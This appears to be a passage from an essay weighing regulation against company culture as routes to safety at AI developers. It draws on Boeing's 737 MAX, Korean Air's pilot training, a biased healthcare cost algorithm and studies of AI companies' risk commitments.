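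Advocates of compulsion can answer that competition takes away a company's freedom to be cautious. A founder who wants to slow down still faces rivals, investors and enormous computing bills. A rule that binds every company removes much of the penalty for caution. Apart from Alcoa, the older companies that improved most did so while outsiders controlled something they wanted. But regulators know less about AI than the companies do, and a badly chosen rule could divert effort into paperwork. The FAA had far more expertise and power over Boeing than any government has over an AI company, and it still missed the problems in Boeing's factories.

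A third view is that both sides are too hopeful about installing safety. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how people, machines and incentives interact rather than from any one part. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. Boeing, for example, told regulators that the control system it was adding to the 737 MAX had performed well on a military tanker, but important differences made the system dangerous in the new aircraft. Similarly, a reporting channel that works in aviation may fail at a company where engineers expect their managers to work out who filed a report.

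Developers with good intentions can still choose a misleading measure. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm whose developers were explicitly worried about bias. The developers estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Because American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, the algorithm underestimated their needs. An AI company full of people who worry about catastrophe could make a similar mistake by trusting a convenient test.

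This view is persuasive about culture but too pessimistic about what individual changes can achieve. Korean Air's new simulator training corrected a specific fault, and pilots flew more safely. Even Kroll and colleagues recommend some specific changes, such as senior safety posts, rewards for habitual doubters and honest self-examination after near misses. Such changes can fix known weaknesses and make it easier for people to look for unknown ones. AI companies have made little progress in looking for unknown weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that most scored close to zero on commitments to search for risks nobody had yet identified.
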